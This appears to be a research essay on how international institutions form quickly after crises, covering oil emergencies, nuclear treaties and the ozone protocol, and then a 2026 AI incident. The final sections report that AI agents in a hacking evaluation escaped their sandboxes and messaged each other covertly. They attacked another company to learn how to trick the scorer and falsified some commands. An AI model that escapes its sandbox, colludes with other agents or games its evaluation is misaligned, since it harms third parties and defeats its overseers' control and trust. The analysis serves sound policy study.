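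One reason the 2017 WannaCry attack produced no new international body is that the remedy was free and each country could apply it alone. A hospital could protect itself by updating Windows, whereas Sweden needed a warning from Moscow to protect itself from the Chernobyl accident in 1986.

Powerful states also had an interest in keeping the existing rules after the WannaCry attack, because a duty to report software flaws would have deprived American, Russian and Chinese intelligence services of some of their best tools. A treaty would have needed North Korea, the suspected attacker, just as the nuclear treaties had needed the Soviet Union. But unlike the Soviet Union after Chernobyl, North Korea had no accident to explain. Governments that were sure who was responsible could act without a new body or other countries' agreement, as American prosecutors did in September 2018 when they charged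 a North Korean programmer over the attack.

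## How did bodies founded in a crisis perform once it had passed?

The International Energy Agency faced an oil shortage four years after its founding, but its members did not use the sharing scheme they had designed for one, either then or in later emergencies. The agency still became useful because its members gradually worked out a looser way of acting together. The nuclear accident treaties are harder to judge because a warning system is little used in years without an accident.

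### The shortage of 1979

Iran's oil exports virtually stopped in December 1978, during the country's revolution. In early March 1979 the board of the International Energy Agency (IEA) warned that supplies could fall short of demand by about 2 million barrels a day. According to the IEA's official history, that was about 5% of members' consumption. The agency's oil-sharing scheme started for the whole group only at a 7% shortfall.

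Instead, the board asked members to cut their combined demand by the missing 2 million barrels. This was a political commitment without legal force. It set no targets for individual countries, so it was hard to hold any government to account for doing too little. The official history concedes that this greatly weakened the measure.

In May, after losing more than 7% of its supplies, Sweden asked for help under the rule that protected a single country. It was the only formal request of its kind in the agency's first twenty years. The founders had made such help very hard to refuse, and had wanted its opponents to be the ones who had to find supporters. The board in effect put that burden on Sweden when it found too little support for starting the scheme and sent the case to the secretariat for study. The secretariat attributed the shortage to a severe winter, technical trouble with Soviet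 deliveries and price controls, among other things. Several large oil companies said they would consider helping, and the shortage eased before the board had to decide.

Oil prices doubled in 1979, to between $25 and $30 a barrel. In autumn 1980 war between Iraq and Iran took another 4 million barrels a day off the market, and by December some cargoes were selling for around $40. This time the importers had large stocks. Ministers urged companies to draw on them and to avoid bidding for expensive single cargoes, and allowed stocks to fall below the required 90 days of imports. The worst was over by January 1981. The energy analysts Badger and Belgrave, quoted in the official history, thought the companies would probably have used their stocks anyway, because business was slack and high interest rates made storing oil expensive. They still gave governments some credit for ending the crisis.

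In *International agencies and the art of the possible* (1982), the political scientist Robert Keohane examines the agency's conduct in these two years. The agency left its formal emergency powers unused and relied on informal bargaining. Keohane argues that helping governments agree is a more important function of international organisations than making and enforcing rules, the role people associate with them. In his view, the agency's staff understood the limits of what they could do, and such organisations "can contribute, at the margin, to increased cooperation".

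This claim fits the Swedish case well, since talks with oil companies offered a way out that the formal rule had not. The claim is modest, and a stronger one would not fit 1979, when informal bargaining did not stop a 5% shortage from doubling the price.

### From a formula to a political decision

The members concluded that they needed a way to act on losses below 7%. In December 1981 the board decided that it would meet promptly in any serious disruption and listed the measures it might choose from, such as cutting consumption or releasing stocks. In July 1984 it added a procedure for releasing stocks together, the Co-ordinated Emergency Response Measures. It works as follows:

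1. The board's chairman finds that the world is losing a significant amount of oil, or is about to, and calls a meeting.
2. The members assess the cause of the disruption, how long it may last and how much oil they have in storage.
3. Those willing to release stocks discuss how much, how fast and for how long. Each government then decides under its own laws.
4. The board adopts an overall plan. Members that release little or nothing are expected to help in another way, for instance by using less oil.

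The old scheme shared out a shortage, whereas releasing stocks adds oil to the market and can calm buyers before a panic starts. By 1984 governments also held far more oil than in 1974.

The drawback is that nothing happens until politicians agree, which the founders had tried to avoid with their nearly automatic formula. The board tried to compensate by committing every member to contribute something, and it kept the old scheme for the worst cases.

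In February 1995 the board went further and decided that even when a loss passed the 7% threshold, it would normally try releasing stocks and saving oil first. The treaty did not change, so the sharing formula remained law, but the members' policy was to avoid using it. Trade in single cargoes had by then grown perhaps twentyfold since the agency's founding, so a country under embargo could more easily buy oil elsewhere.

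### The stock releases

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, and the UN embargo that followed removed 4.3 million barrels of oil a day from the market. A week after the invasion, the International Energy Agency's board decided not to act, because other producers could make up the loss. Over the next five months, the agency prepared a plan that set a figure for each country, which its 1979 request had not done.

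The agency activated the plan on 17 January 1991, the day the air campaign against Iraq began. The plan was to make 2.5 million barrels a day available to the market within 15 days. Of this, 2 million were to come from stocks, 400,000 from lower consumption, and 100,000 from other fuels and spare production.

| Year | Cause | Oil offered |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | Gulf War | 2.5 million barrels a day, including savings |
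| 2005 | Hurricanes Katrina and Rita | 60 million barrels |
| 2011 | Civil war in Libya | 60 million barrels |
| 2022 | Russia's invasion of Ukraine (two releases) | 182.7 million barrels |
| 2026 | War in Iran | 400 million barrels |

The 2022 total comes from the Irish Examiner's *IEA agrees to release emergency oil reserves* (2026). The 1991 figure is a planned daily rate, so it cannot be compared directly with the others.

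In 2005, Hurricane Katrina damaged oil facilities in the United States, the largest member of the International Energy Agency. The agency's founders had expected members to need protection from Arab exporters, but the emergency procedure adopted in 1984 could handle a storm as well as an embargo.

### The war in Iran

Strikes on Iran began on 28 February 2026, and the war almost closed the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route out of the Persian Gulf. On 11 March the 32 members of the International Energy Agency (IEA) unanimously agreed to release 400 million barrels of oil. The IEA (2026) called this by far its largest release, and the supply disruption the largest in the history of the oil market.

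Each government then sent in its own plan. The country figures the IEA (2026) published later in March add up to 426 million barrels. The United States offered 172.2 million and Japan 79.8 million, together almost 60% of the total. Canada and Mexico offered extra production. France, which had refused to join in 1974, offered 14.6 million. Two members, Slovakia and Switzerland, were not on the list.

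Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, announced that the country would start releasing oil as early as 16 March without formal approval from the International Energy Agency, according to AOG Digital's *IEA Unleashes Record 400M Barrel Oil Stockpile Release Amid Iran War Disruptions*. The looser arrangement let a worried government act first, and the agency's decision brought in the others.

The release was slower than the March announcement might suggest. Members had released about 330 million barrels by 15 October, according to Xinhua's *IEA says total oil stock releases to exceed 400 mln barrels* (2026). That is roughly 1.5 million barrels a day since mid-March, well below the rate planned in 1991. The board promised to release the remaining 100 million or so promptly, but "in line with national circumstances", which leaves the timing to each government.

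The oil in storage also did not match the fuel in short supply. About 70% of the oil in the March plans was crude, which must be refined before use. The wars in Iran and Ukraine had damaged refineries, and by October diesel prices had reached records in many countries (Abnett and Hansen, 2026, *IEA to accelerate oil reserve release*). That month the board agreed to speed up the release and give priority to diesel, and members were to supply more than 20 million barrels of it.

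Without the agency, governments would probably still have released oil, as Japan's announcement suggests. But the importers took only eleven days to agree on a record release in 2026, whereas in 1973 they had no joint stocks to release and could not agree even to start the scheme they had. The agency could not reopen the strait, though it said that doing so mattered more than the stocks.

### The nuclear conventions since 1987

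The convention on early notification has grown from thirteen parties in autumn 1987 to 136. They include 31 countries with working nuclear power plants, according to the NEA. Four of the parties are organisations, including WHO and the World Meteorological Organization, which can help track radioactivity in the air. Kyrgyzstan joined in October 2025.

The IAEA and its members hold drills for nuclear accidents. The largest take place every few years, and the one in June 2025 simulated a severe accident at Romania's Cernavodă plant.

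The convention on assistance has been useful mostly for accidents that had nothing to do with power plants. In September 1987 scrap collectors in Goiânia, Brazil, took apart a radiotherapy machine from an abandoned clinic. Four people died of radiation, and Brazil asked the IAEA for help. Since then, requests have mostly concerned lost or mishandled radiation sources from hospitals and industry. The treaty applies to these accidents because it covers any radiological emergency, although its drafters were thinking of reactors.

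The duty to warn has had a more mixed record. During the Fukushima accident of 2011, Japan was in touch with the IAEA from the first day, but other governments complained about incomplete information, and the agency's director general flew to Tokyo to ask for more. The treaty obliged Japan to send data but gave nobody the task of judging what the data meant for people abroad. The United States told its citizens to stay 80 kilometres from the plant while Japan was evacuating people within 20 kilometres. After Fukushima, the agency gained a larger role in analysing such accidents.

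In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across much of Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance from nuclear fuel. The levels were harmless in most places. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large reprocessing plant called Mayak. Russia denied that the plant was the source, and no state gave a warning under the convention. Even a government that admitted the release could have argued that it was too small to matter abroad, since the convention leaves that judgement to the state where the accident happens.

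The drafters had not considered a plant under one state's jurisdiction and another's control, which is what happened when Russian troops seized Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia plant, the largest in Europe, in March 2022. Either jurisdiction or control is enough to create the duty to warn, so each government could leave the warning to the other. The IAEA stationed its own staff at the plant from September 2022. They could report what they saw, which is more than the convention provides for, but they depended on Russia to let them in.

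It is uncertain how often governments have formally invoked the duty to notify. The number of messages to the IAEA is a poor guide, because a government can report an incident without declaring that the treaty's conditions are met. No state admitted to the release in the ruthenium case, the best-known test since 1986 of whether a state would acknowledge a release that others had already detected.

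### How long international organisations live

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's *Death of international organizations* (2018) traced 561 organisations that governments founded between 1815 and 2005. By 2015, 218 of them (39%) had ceased to exist, at an average age of 23 years, and about a fifth of those had ended within ten years of being founded. Of the 218, successors replaced 61, governments dissolved 58, 48 gradually stopped operating, and only four ended because their founding treaty expired.

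Technical and scientific organisations lasted longer than most. At any given age, their risk of ending was about 40% lower than that of economic organisations with otherwise similar recorded features. Organisations with many members also did better, though this may be because successful organisations attract more members.

The evidence on whether organisations with narrow tasks are less likely to survive is mixed. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni concludes that broad functions help an organisation survive, because it can shift to other work when one task disappears. But on the study's separate measure of scope, narrow organisations were no more likely to end than broad ones. Many of the longest survivors, such as the Universal Postal Union, founded in 1874, have one practical job and members all over the world.

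An organisation can also survive without doing much. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, classified 70 economic organisations by whether they met and whether their members traded as much as the size of their economies and the distance between them would predict. About 52% were alive and 10% were dead. The other 38% were "zombies", which kept meeting while their members traded less than expected. Organisations with more independent staff, and with headquarters in cities where people wanted to work, were more likely to be alive. Trade is a crude measure, because a war or problems at a border can reduce it even if the staff work hard.

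Debre and Dijkstra (2020) studied 150 organisations in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order* and found that secretariat size was the only significant predictor of whether an organisation died. The flexibility of treaty clauses was not a significant predictor. Debre and Dijkstra acknowledge that the causation could run the other way, since powerful states may give more staff to organisations they already want to keep.

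None of these studies separates organisations born in a crisis from the rest. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni recorded each organisation's region, membership, purpose and scope but not why governments founded it, and notes that the circumstances of founding may distort the results on age. That sample also leaves out bodies that other organisations created, such as the Counter-Terrorism Committee and the UN Ebola mission. Gray's sample contains only organisations that promote free trade. The statistics therefore cannot establish whether founding a body in haste shortens its life, though they do show that survival alone is weak evidence of success.

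### Did haste do lasting damage?

The energy agency's founders set the threshold for sharing oil too high, as events in 1979 showed. They had prepared for another embargo, in which particular countries would lose their oil, but the harm in 1979 came mainly from rising prices. More time would probably not have helped them, because officials had no experience of a small shortage raising prices so much. The treaty gave the board general powers to adopt new measures, so the members could correct the mistake by decisions in Paris, without asking their parliaments to approve a new treaty.

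Governments have never corrected the original faults in the nuclear treaties, which still lack a practical test for when a country must warn others and do not make reports of weapons accidents compulsory. The test is probably missing because the drafters were rushed. They had a proposal for one, and a few more weeks might have produced a compromise. The nuclear powers were unlikely to give way on weapons accidents however long the talks lasted.

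Narrow tasks made these arrangements easier to found, but the energy agency later took on wider work. It now collects data from more than 180 countries and works on climate change and critical minerals. Its 32 members and its associate countries, which include China and India, account for more than 80% of the world's energy consumption, according to the IEA. The wider work has kept the agency active during the long periods between oil emergencies.

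The agency's host, the OECD, began with an even narrower purpose. The United States quickly set up its predecessor, the Organisation for European Economic Co-operation, in 1948 to run the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for post-war Europe. In *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality*, Gray (2026) describes how the organisation lost its purpose when the aid ran out in the 1950s, but its members kept meeting. They used those meetings to turn it into the OECD in 1961, and in 1974 the OECD was able to host the energy agency. Gray therefore warns against closing every inactive organisation, since a dormant one can keep its legal powers and expertise at low cost until governments need them again.

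The nuclear conventions can likewise stay narrow because they cost little between accidents, as long as members keep their contact points staffed and continue to practise.

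## Which conditions made speed possible?

Governments created six bodies or sets of duties within thirteen months of a shock. Seven other proposals that followed a shock took years, shrank into voluntary promises or failed. This section looks for conditions that distinguish the six from the seven and that an observer could have checked at the time. "Political will" explains little of the difference, because it is easiest to detect after governments have acted.

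### Two published lists

Two such lists already exist, both written with AI in mind. One is in an essay on "warning shots" in a newsletter on AI geopolitics. A warning shot is an incident that makes a larger danger believable without itself being the catastrophe. The essay covers Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the ozone layer and COVID-19, and its conclusion is that an international agreement is more likely if five conditions already hold:

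- an established organisation with the expertise and standing to bring governments together and draft a treaty quickly
- clear attribution, in the sense of unambiguous evidence of what caused the harm
- damage that crosses borders and affects several countries directly
- political alignment, meaning incentives that overcome the usual obstacles, such as rivalry between powers
- a technical or policy remedy that governments can use at once

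In Chatham House's comparison of crises, Wilkinson and colleagues name four factors. Framing determines whether people see an isolated failure or a danger that needs an exceptional response. The Security Council framed Ebola as such a danger when it declared the epidemic a threat to peace. The response stalls unless authority is concentrated in a few hands and others accept it as legitimate. Officials also need an established route for turning decisions into action, such as a legal mandate, a forum or an emergency procedure. The main players' incentives must align well enough to sustain the reform after the crisis.

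Both lists include "political alignment" as a condition. This is hard to tell apart from success, because governments sign agreements when their interests align. It is more useful to ask what causes the alignment, for instance whether the proposal requires little from governments or whether its opponents can be ignored.

Wilkinson and colleagues also expect durable reform to follow mainly from events that hurt all the major powers equally, but several of the fast cases do not fit. The 1973 embargo hit the Dutch and spared the British, the fallout from Chernobyl landed mostly on Europe, and the attacks of 2001 struck one country. The energy agency and the nuclear treaties have still lasted for decades. Wilkinson and colleagues are also pessimistic about crises in which everyone can blame one actor, but blame was one reason Moscow wanted a treaty in 1986.

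### Eight conditions

The eight conditions below include most of those on both lists and three more that the earlier cases suggest: a narrow task, the freedom to leave out objectors, and little loss of sovereignty. Each has a test that readers can apply themselves, and they may reach a different answer.

| Condition | The answer is "yes" if |
|---|---|
| Host institution | An organisation to which the main governments already belonged could house the body or take on the task |
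| Existing draft | Governments or their agencies already had a text or working procedure, even a voluntary one, for the core of the proposal |
| Narrow task | The proposal dealt with one problem |
| Clear attribution | Within weeks, governments knew what had caused the event and who, if anyone, was responsible |
| Harm across borders | Something that began in one country hurt people in another |
| Powerful sponsor | At least one major power or bloc pushed for the proposal |
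| Objectors optional | The others could go ahead without the objectors and still have something worth having |
| Low cost to sovereignty | The proposal did not oblige governments to admit inspectors, rewrite important laws or give up resources |

### Thirteen cases

The table has a row for each proposal rather than each disaster, because Chernobyl, COVID-19 and the oil crisis each led to one fast result and one slow one. It omits the Law of the Sea because no shock preceded it, Syria's chemical disarmament because the organisation and the treaty already existed, and the clean-up of the Rhine because it was regional.

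| Proposal | Host | Draft | Narrow | Attribution | Harm across borders | Sponsor | Objectors optional | Low cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fast** | | | | | | | | |
| International Energy Agency, 1974 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nuclear accident treaties, 1986 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Counter-Terrorism Committee, 2001 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
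| Financial Stability Board, 2009 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| UN Ebola mission, 2014 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ACT-Accelerator, 2020 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Slow, weakened or abandoned** | | | | | | | | |
| Oil producers' and consumers' conference, 1974–77 | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Warning and assistance treaties after Three Mile Island, 1979 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
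| Code for multinational companies after Bhopal, 1984 | No | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Binding reactor safety rules after Chernobyl, 1986 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Compulsory plant reviews after Fukushima, 2011 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Cyber convention after WannaCry, 2017 | No | No | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Pandemic Agreement, from 2020 | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
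| **"Yes" among the 6 fast** | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| **"Yes" among the 7 others** | 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

Several of these answers are open to dispute:

- The attacks of 2001 count as harm across borders because the attackers came from abroad, although the destruction was in the United States.
- The Counter-Terrorism Committee's task counts as narrow because its job was to check states' reports. The resolution that created it was much wider.
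- The energy agency's task also counts as narrow. Its members agreed to co-operate on long-term energy policy too, but the heaviest obligations concerned oil emergencies.
- The Ebola mission had a draft only in the sense that peacekeeping gave the planners a working model. Nobody had written a plan for a UN health mission.
- COVID-19 fails the attribution test because governments disputed where the virus came from, though scientists identified the virus itself quickly.
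- The ACT-Accelerator could start without the United States and China, but COVAX later had to compete with rich countries' own orders. A stricter reader might answer "no" under "objectors optional".
- The treaties proposed in 1979 count as cheap because governments accepted the same two duties seven years later.
- France and Germany were sponsors after Fukushima. The sponsor column records support only, and American resistance to the reviews appears under "objectors optional".

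### Reading the columns

All six fast cases had a host institution, an existing draft, harm that crossed borders and a powerful sponsor. Even together, these conditions did not guarantee speed. The proposal for binding reactor safety rules had all four and still took eight years to produce a treaty, which contained only general principles.

Clear attribution does little to distinguish the fast cases from the others, since five of the fast cases had it and so did four of the others. According to the newsletter essay, the dispute over the origin of COVID-19 is a notable barrier to the kind of quick technical co-operation that followed Chernobyl. The dispute certainly soured relations between governments, but the ACT-Accelerator still began within twelve weeks because its founders needed to know which virus they were fighting, not where it came from. Attribution probably matters most when the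 remedy depends on the culprit's behaviour, as a duty to warn did in 1986.

The conditions in the last two columns account for most of the speed. In every fast case, the founders either could proceed without the objectors or asked little of anyone. The energy agency and the Counter-Terrorism Committee imposed heavy obligations, but France could stay out of the agency, and only five governments had a veto in the Security Council. The nuclear treaties needed the Soviet Union and the other nuclear powers, but required very little of them. The remaining three cases met both conditions.

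Among the seven others, only the 1979 proposals had either low cost or objectors whose participation was optional. They were cheap, but they lacked harm across borders, a draft and a sponsor. A rule requiring at least one of these three, plus either low cost or optional objectors, therefore sorts all thirteen cases correctly. The table cannot show which of the three was decisive. Harm across borders is the most likely, because it helps to explain the other two. Governments that had suffered nothing from Three Mile Island had little reason to sponsor a treaty.

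Comparing proposals that followed the same shock is more reliable than counting cases, since much of the background is the same. After Chernobyl, the same governments discussed the duty to warn and the safety rules in the same agency in the same year, and the two rows differ only in the column for loss of sovereignty. Another possible explanation is that rules for many types of reactor take longer to write even when every government is willing. But the agency had voluntary standards to start from, and several governments objected to compulsion itself.

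The other two pairs are less clear comparisons because the members of each differ in four columns. They are the ACT-Accelerator and the Pandemic Agreement, and the energy agency and the conference that France wanted with the oil producers. In both pairs, the slow proposal was broader, had no existing draft and could not succeed without the governments that disagreed with it. African countries control access to many of the pathogens and richer countries have most of the manufacturers, so neither side can usefully conclude the Pandemic Agreement alone.

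### The ozone hole as a test

If a draft and a host matter this much, preparation may matter more than the shock. The ozone layer is the usual example and a good test, because historians know the dates precisely.

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, stable chemicals that manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, break apart in ultraviolet light and release chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, which protects life on the ground from that light. In May 1985, British scientists reported that spring ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol 28 months later, in September 1987. It froze CFC use at the 1986 level and required cuts to 80% of that level by 1994 and 50% by 1999.

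The fairly quick response to the ozone hole built on earlier work. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) had been working on ozone depletion since 1975 and had a plan of action by 1976, according to UNEP's *Vienna Convention at 40*. On 22 March 1985, weeks before the Antarctic paper appeared, a conference in Vienna adopted a general convention on the ozone layer. Negotiators had failed to agree on a protocol limiting CFCs in time for the conference, so the delegates asked for new talks and authorised a further conference to adopt one "if possible in 1987", according to UNEP's *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer Final Act* (1985). Governments met that date, which they had set before the ozone hole became public.

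Participants in the Montreal Protocol talks also played down the ozone hole. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, told the US Senate that during the talks most scientists regarded the hole as an anomaly, because it did not fit their models and might have had natural causes (*The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, 2005). He called the treaty preventive action and "not a response to harmful developments or events". Albritton, in *Stratospheric Ozone Depletion*, likewise writes that scientists did not offer the hole as a reason for the protocol because its cause was unsettled.

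According to forecasts, the world would lose about a tenth of its ozone in less than 75 years if CFC emissions kept growing by 3% a year. Freezing emissions would limit the average loss to 1 or 2%, but the loss would still reach about 4% at 40 degrees north and up to 7% at 60 degrees, which was the argument for cutting emissions rather than just freezing them.

By contrast, *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole*, published by Britain's public research funder, UKRI, says the discovery "led directly" to the Montreal Protocol. It cites a 2015 analysis by the consultancy Deloitte, which estimated that the protocol would have come five to ten years later without the discovery. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers, stresses that scientists could show politicians a picture of the hole.

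An estimate like Deloitte's depends on a guess about how long the opponents would have held out. The European Community led a formidable resistance, and Benedick's team once found an official Community instruction drafted on the letterhead of a French CFC producer. Both UKRI and Benedick have an interest in their accounts, UKRI because it wants to show the impact of British research and Benedick because he wants to show the negotiators' foresight. The two accounts can partly be reconciled. The scientists kept the ozone hole out of the formal case, but ministers and voters had heard of it, and it may well have made resistance harder to defend.

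The ozone hole had a clearer effect after the Montreal Protocol was signed. About two weeks after the signing, an expedition announced preliminary results showing high levels of chlorine and the worst seasonal ozone loss yet over Antarctica. In March 1988 an international panel established that CFCs and related chemicals were responsible. Governments later extended the protocol from 8 controlled chemicals to more than 90 and brought the deadlines forward.

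Of the eight conditions, the protocol had a host, a draft, a narrow task and a powerful sponsor, the United States. But the European Community made too much CFC to be left out, and the protocol required whole industries to change. Based on the pattern in the table, it should have been slow, and it took thirteen years from the first warning. Preparation explains why governments met their target date in 1987, but it was not enough by itself, since ten years of UNEP's work had produced a convention with no limits on CFCs.

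A date can also partly substitute for a shock. Manulak (2022), in *Change in Global Environmental Politics*, argues that governments reform institutions when they expect others to do so at the same time, and that a prominent anniversary can create this expectation, as a crisis can. More than a third of the UN's global environmental treaties date from two two-year periods, in the early 1970s and the early 1990s. The second period came around the 1992 Earth Summit, which marked twenty years since an earlier conference in Stockholm and followed no particular disaster. This is hard to reconcile with the claim in *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) that major change in global institutions "requires crisis". Without a crisis, however, governments may wait a long time for a suitable date.

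### New bodies or larger old ones

Manulak gives some support to Wilkinson and colleagues' view that crises rarely create new institutions. After COVID-19, some institutions adapted in small steps, but the large reforms many people had hoped for did not happen.

The six fast cases mostly fit this pattern. Only the energy agency was both new and lasting, and even it used the OECD's legal status. The Ebola mission and the ACT-Accelerator closed within a few years, and the Financial Stability Board, the Counter-Terrorism Committee and the nuclear treaties extended older arrangements.

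This reasoning is somewhat circular. If a host institution helps make speed possible, bodies created quickly will nearly always look like extensions of something older. The label "extension" is also a poor guide to how much changed. The Counter-Terrorism Committee was hardly a new body, yet the resolution that created it immediately placed duties on every UN member.

### How far thirteen cases can go

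Eight yes-or-no conditions allow 256 combinations, and the thirteen cases cover twelve of them. With so few cases, it is easy to find a rule that fits them all, but classifying one case differently can break it. The version of the rule based on harm across borders fails if the attacks of 2001 do not count as such harm. The version based on drafts fails if the Ebola mission had no real draft. The version based on sponsors fails if West Germany's request for a safety review in 1979 counts as sponsorship.

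Hindsight affects the answers too. An existing draft is easy to recognise once negotiators have used it, but when a disaster produced no new body, it is much harder to identify the draft they would have used. Where founders went ahead without objectors, it also seems obvious afterwards that they could do so.

Levy, Young and Zürn (1995), in *The Study of International Regimes*, survey research on how states create shared rules and doubt that any conditions are necessary. Different routes can lead to the same result, so they expect the search for necessary conditions to be "relatively fruitless" and recommend describing the routes instead. The table suggests at least two routes. Founders can demand a lot from only a willing group, as the oil importers did, or include everybody and demand little, as the nuclear negotiators did.

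The cases are also famous. People remember Chernobyl partly because treaties followed, and accidents that led to no treaties tend to be forgotten, apart from a few as large as Bhopal. Adding more cases would help only if someone chose them without looking at the outcome. AI Impacts, a research group, has compiled a list of warning events with the harm each caused and the policies that followed, but its nuclear entries include Three Mile Island and Chernobyl again. It would be fairer to start from a complete register of accidents in one industry and count how many led to any international proposal.

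## Would an AI incident have a clear cause and harm across borders?

Rules for AI developers would depend on the culprit's behaviour, as the duty to warn did after Chernobyl. So an AI incident would probably need both a clear cause and harm across borders to produce a new international body. The best test so far is the break-in of July 2026, when AI agents that the American company OpenAI was testing attacked another company, Hugging Face.

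### Tracing a cloud and tracing a program

When fallout from Chernobyl set off an alarm at Sweden's Forsmark plant, Soviet officials had told nobody abroad about the explosion, but the Swedes could work out the source without them. Anyone with a detector can measure fallout, and its composition shows what kind of source it came from. For example, a reactor that has run for months contains caesium-134, which a bomb hardly produces. The wind showed which direction the fallout had come from, and few reactors lay upwind. Scientists traced the ruthenium cloud of 2017 in much the same way, without Russia's help.

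An AI system leaves no such trace abroad. The evidence of what it did and why is in records: the instructions it received, the commands it ran, and the reasoning that many models write out as they work, known as the chain of thought. The developer usually holds these records, or the company that runs the model does. A victim sees only what reached its own computers, and from there three different causes can look the same:

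- In a model error, nobody asked for the attack.
- In a case of misuse, somebody told the model to attack.
- In a case of poor deployment, the staff running the model gave it access or freedom that it should not have had.

The victim's logs would show the same stolen passwords in all three cases. The causes can also combine, as they did in July.

### The break-in

OpenAI was running a test, ExploitGym, on many agents, which are AI programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through a specified flaw and bring back a hidden string of data as proof. The agents worked on isolated virtual computers with no direct internet access and no permitted way to contact each other. For the test, OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards that its public products have, to measure how well the models could hack.

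Some of the 898 tasks were probably impossible. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of them, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Agents stuck on such tasks began leaving messages for each other in a software store inside OpenAI's network, and used flaws in that store to reach the internet. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, a New York company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The agents ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers from 11 July, and the attack ended on 13 July.

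### Ten days to a name

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and stopped it. When it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it already knew that an autonomous AI system had got in through a malicious dataset, and it had a log of more than 17,000 events. But it did not know which model the attacker had used, or whether it was a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Commercial American models refused to process the attack commands in the log, so the company used a Chinese open-weight model to read it.

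On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Two days later a security alert at OpenAI flagged an odd use of credentials. On 20 July its staff connected this to the attack after they asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that it already had, according to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. OpenAI announced on 21 July that it was responsible.

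The cause was identified ten days after the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers and five days after Hugging Face announced the incident. That is fairly quick compared with the seven months governments took to blame North Korea for WannaCry, though Moscow admitted to Chernobyl in two days. Identifying the cause depended on matching two sets of logs, one of which only OpenAI had.

OpenAI had also missed earlier chances to investigate. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and on-call staff decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). If the company had also overlooked the 19 July alert, or kept quiet about it, Hugging Face might still not know who attacked it. If criminals had used a downloaded model, no developer would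 have had the other half of the evidence.

### Six days on the premises

For more than a week after the disclosure, outsiders depended on the two companies even for basic facts. As of 24 July, neither had given the exact date of the attack, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI then invited in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood spent six days at OpenAI and read, or had software read, the records of about 1,300 agents. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free computing.

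Their report of 26 August changed the accepted account of the motive. OpenAI (2026) had first said that the models broke into Hugging Face to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that, within hours of finding each other, the agents could already generate the right answer to any task. But the agents assumed that the automatic scorer would check how they had obtained it, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved the agents' results.

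The investigators acknowledge that OpenAI chose the dates they could examine, which excluded the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and that it could remove confidential information from the report. Agents had falsified some commands in about 7% of the records, apparently as small experiments. The records were so long that the investigators relied on an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to analyse them. Some of the attacking agents ran on the same model, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. They also admit that they took care not to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders, though they stand by their conclusions.

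Two critics quoted by Common Dreams, Arnold and Llerena, say that, as far as they know, everyone who examined the incident did so with OpenAI's consent. After Chernobyl, by contrast, foreign governments had their own measurements to compare with the Soviet account.

### American victims

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories, Axios reports. They also obtained credentials and some internal data. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets, but advised users to replace their access tokens. The agents also used four accounts on other services and read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI. A Hugging Face employee, Adrien Carreira, noticed that they had run every destructive command to the cloud service only as a simulation, according to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face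 drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*.

The victims named in these accounts are American companies. Hugging Face has users worldwide, so a more destructive attack could have harmed people in dozens of countries within a day, but this one did not. By the test applied to the thirteen earlier proposals, the break-in hardly counts as harm across borders.

Kahn and Forlini (2026) report in *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* that some security experts had expected governments to act only after a "Three Mile Island for AI". The comparison fits, perhaps better than those experts intended, because Three Mile Island also did no harm abroad and led governments to voluntary guidelines instead of treaties.

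### Rogue agents or a careless company?

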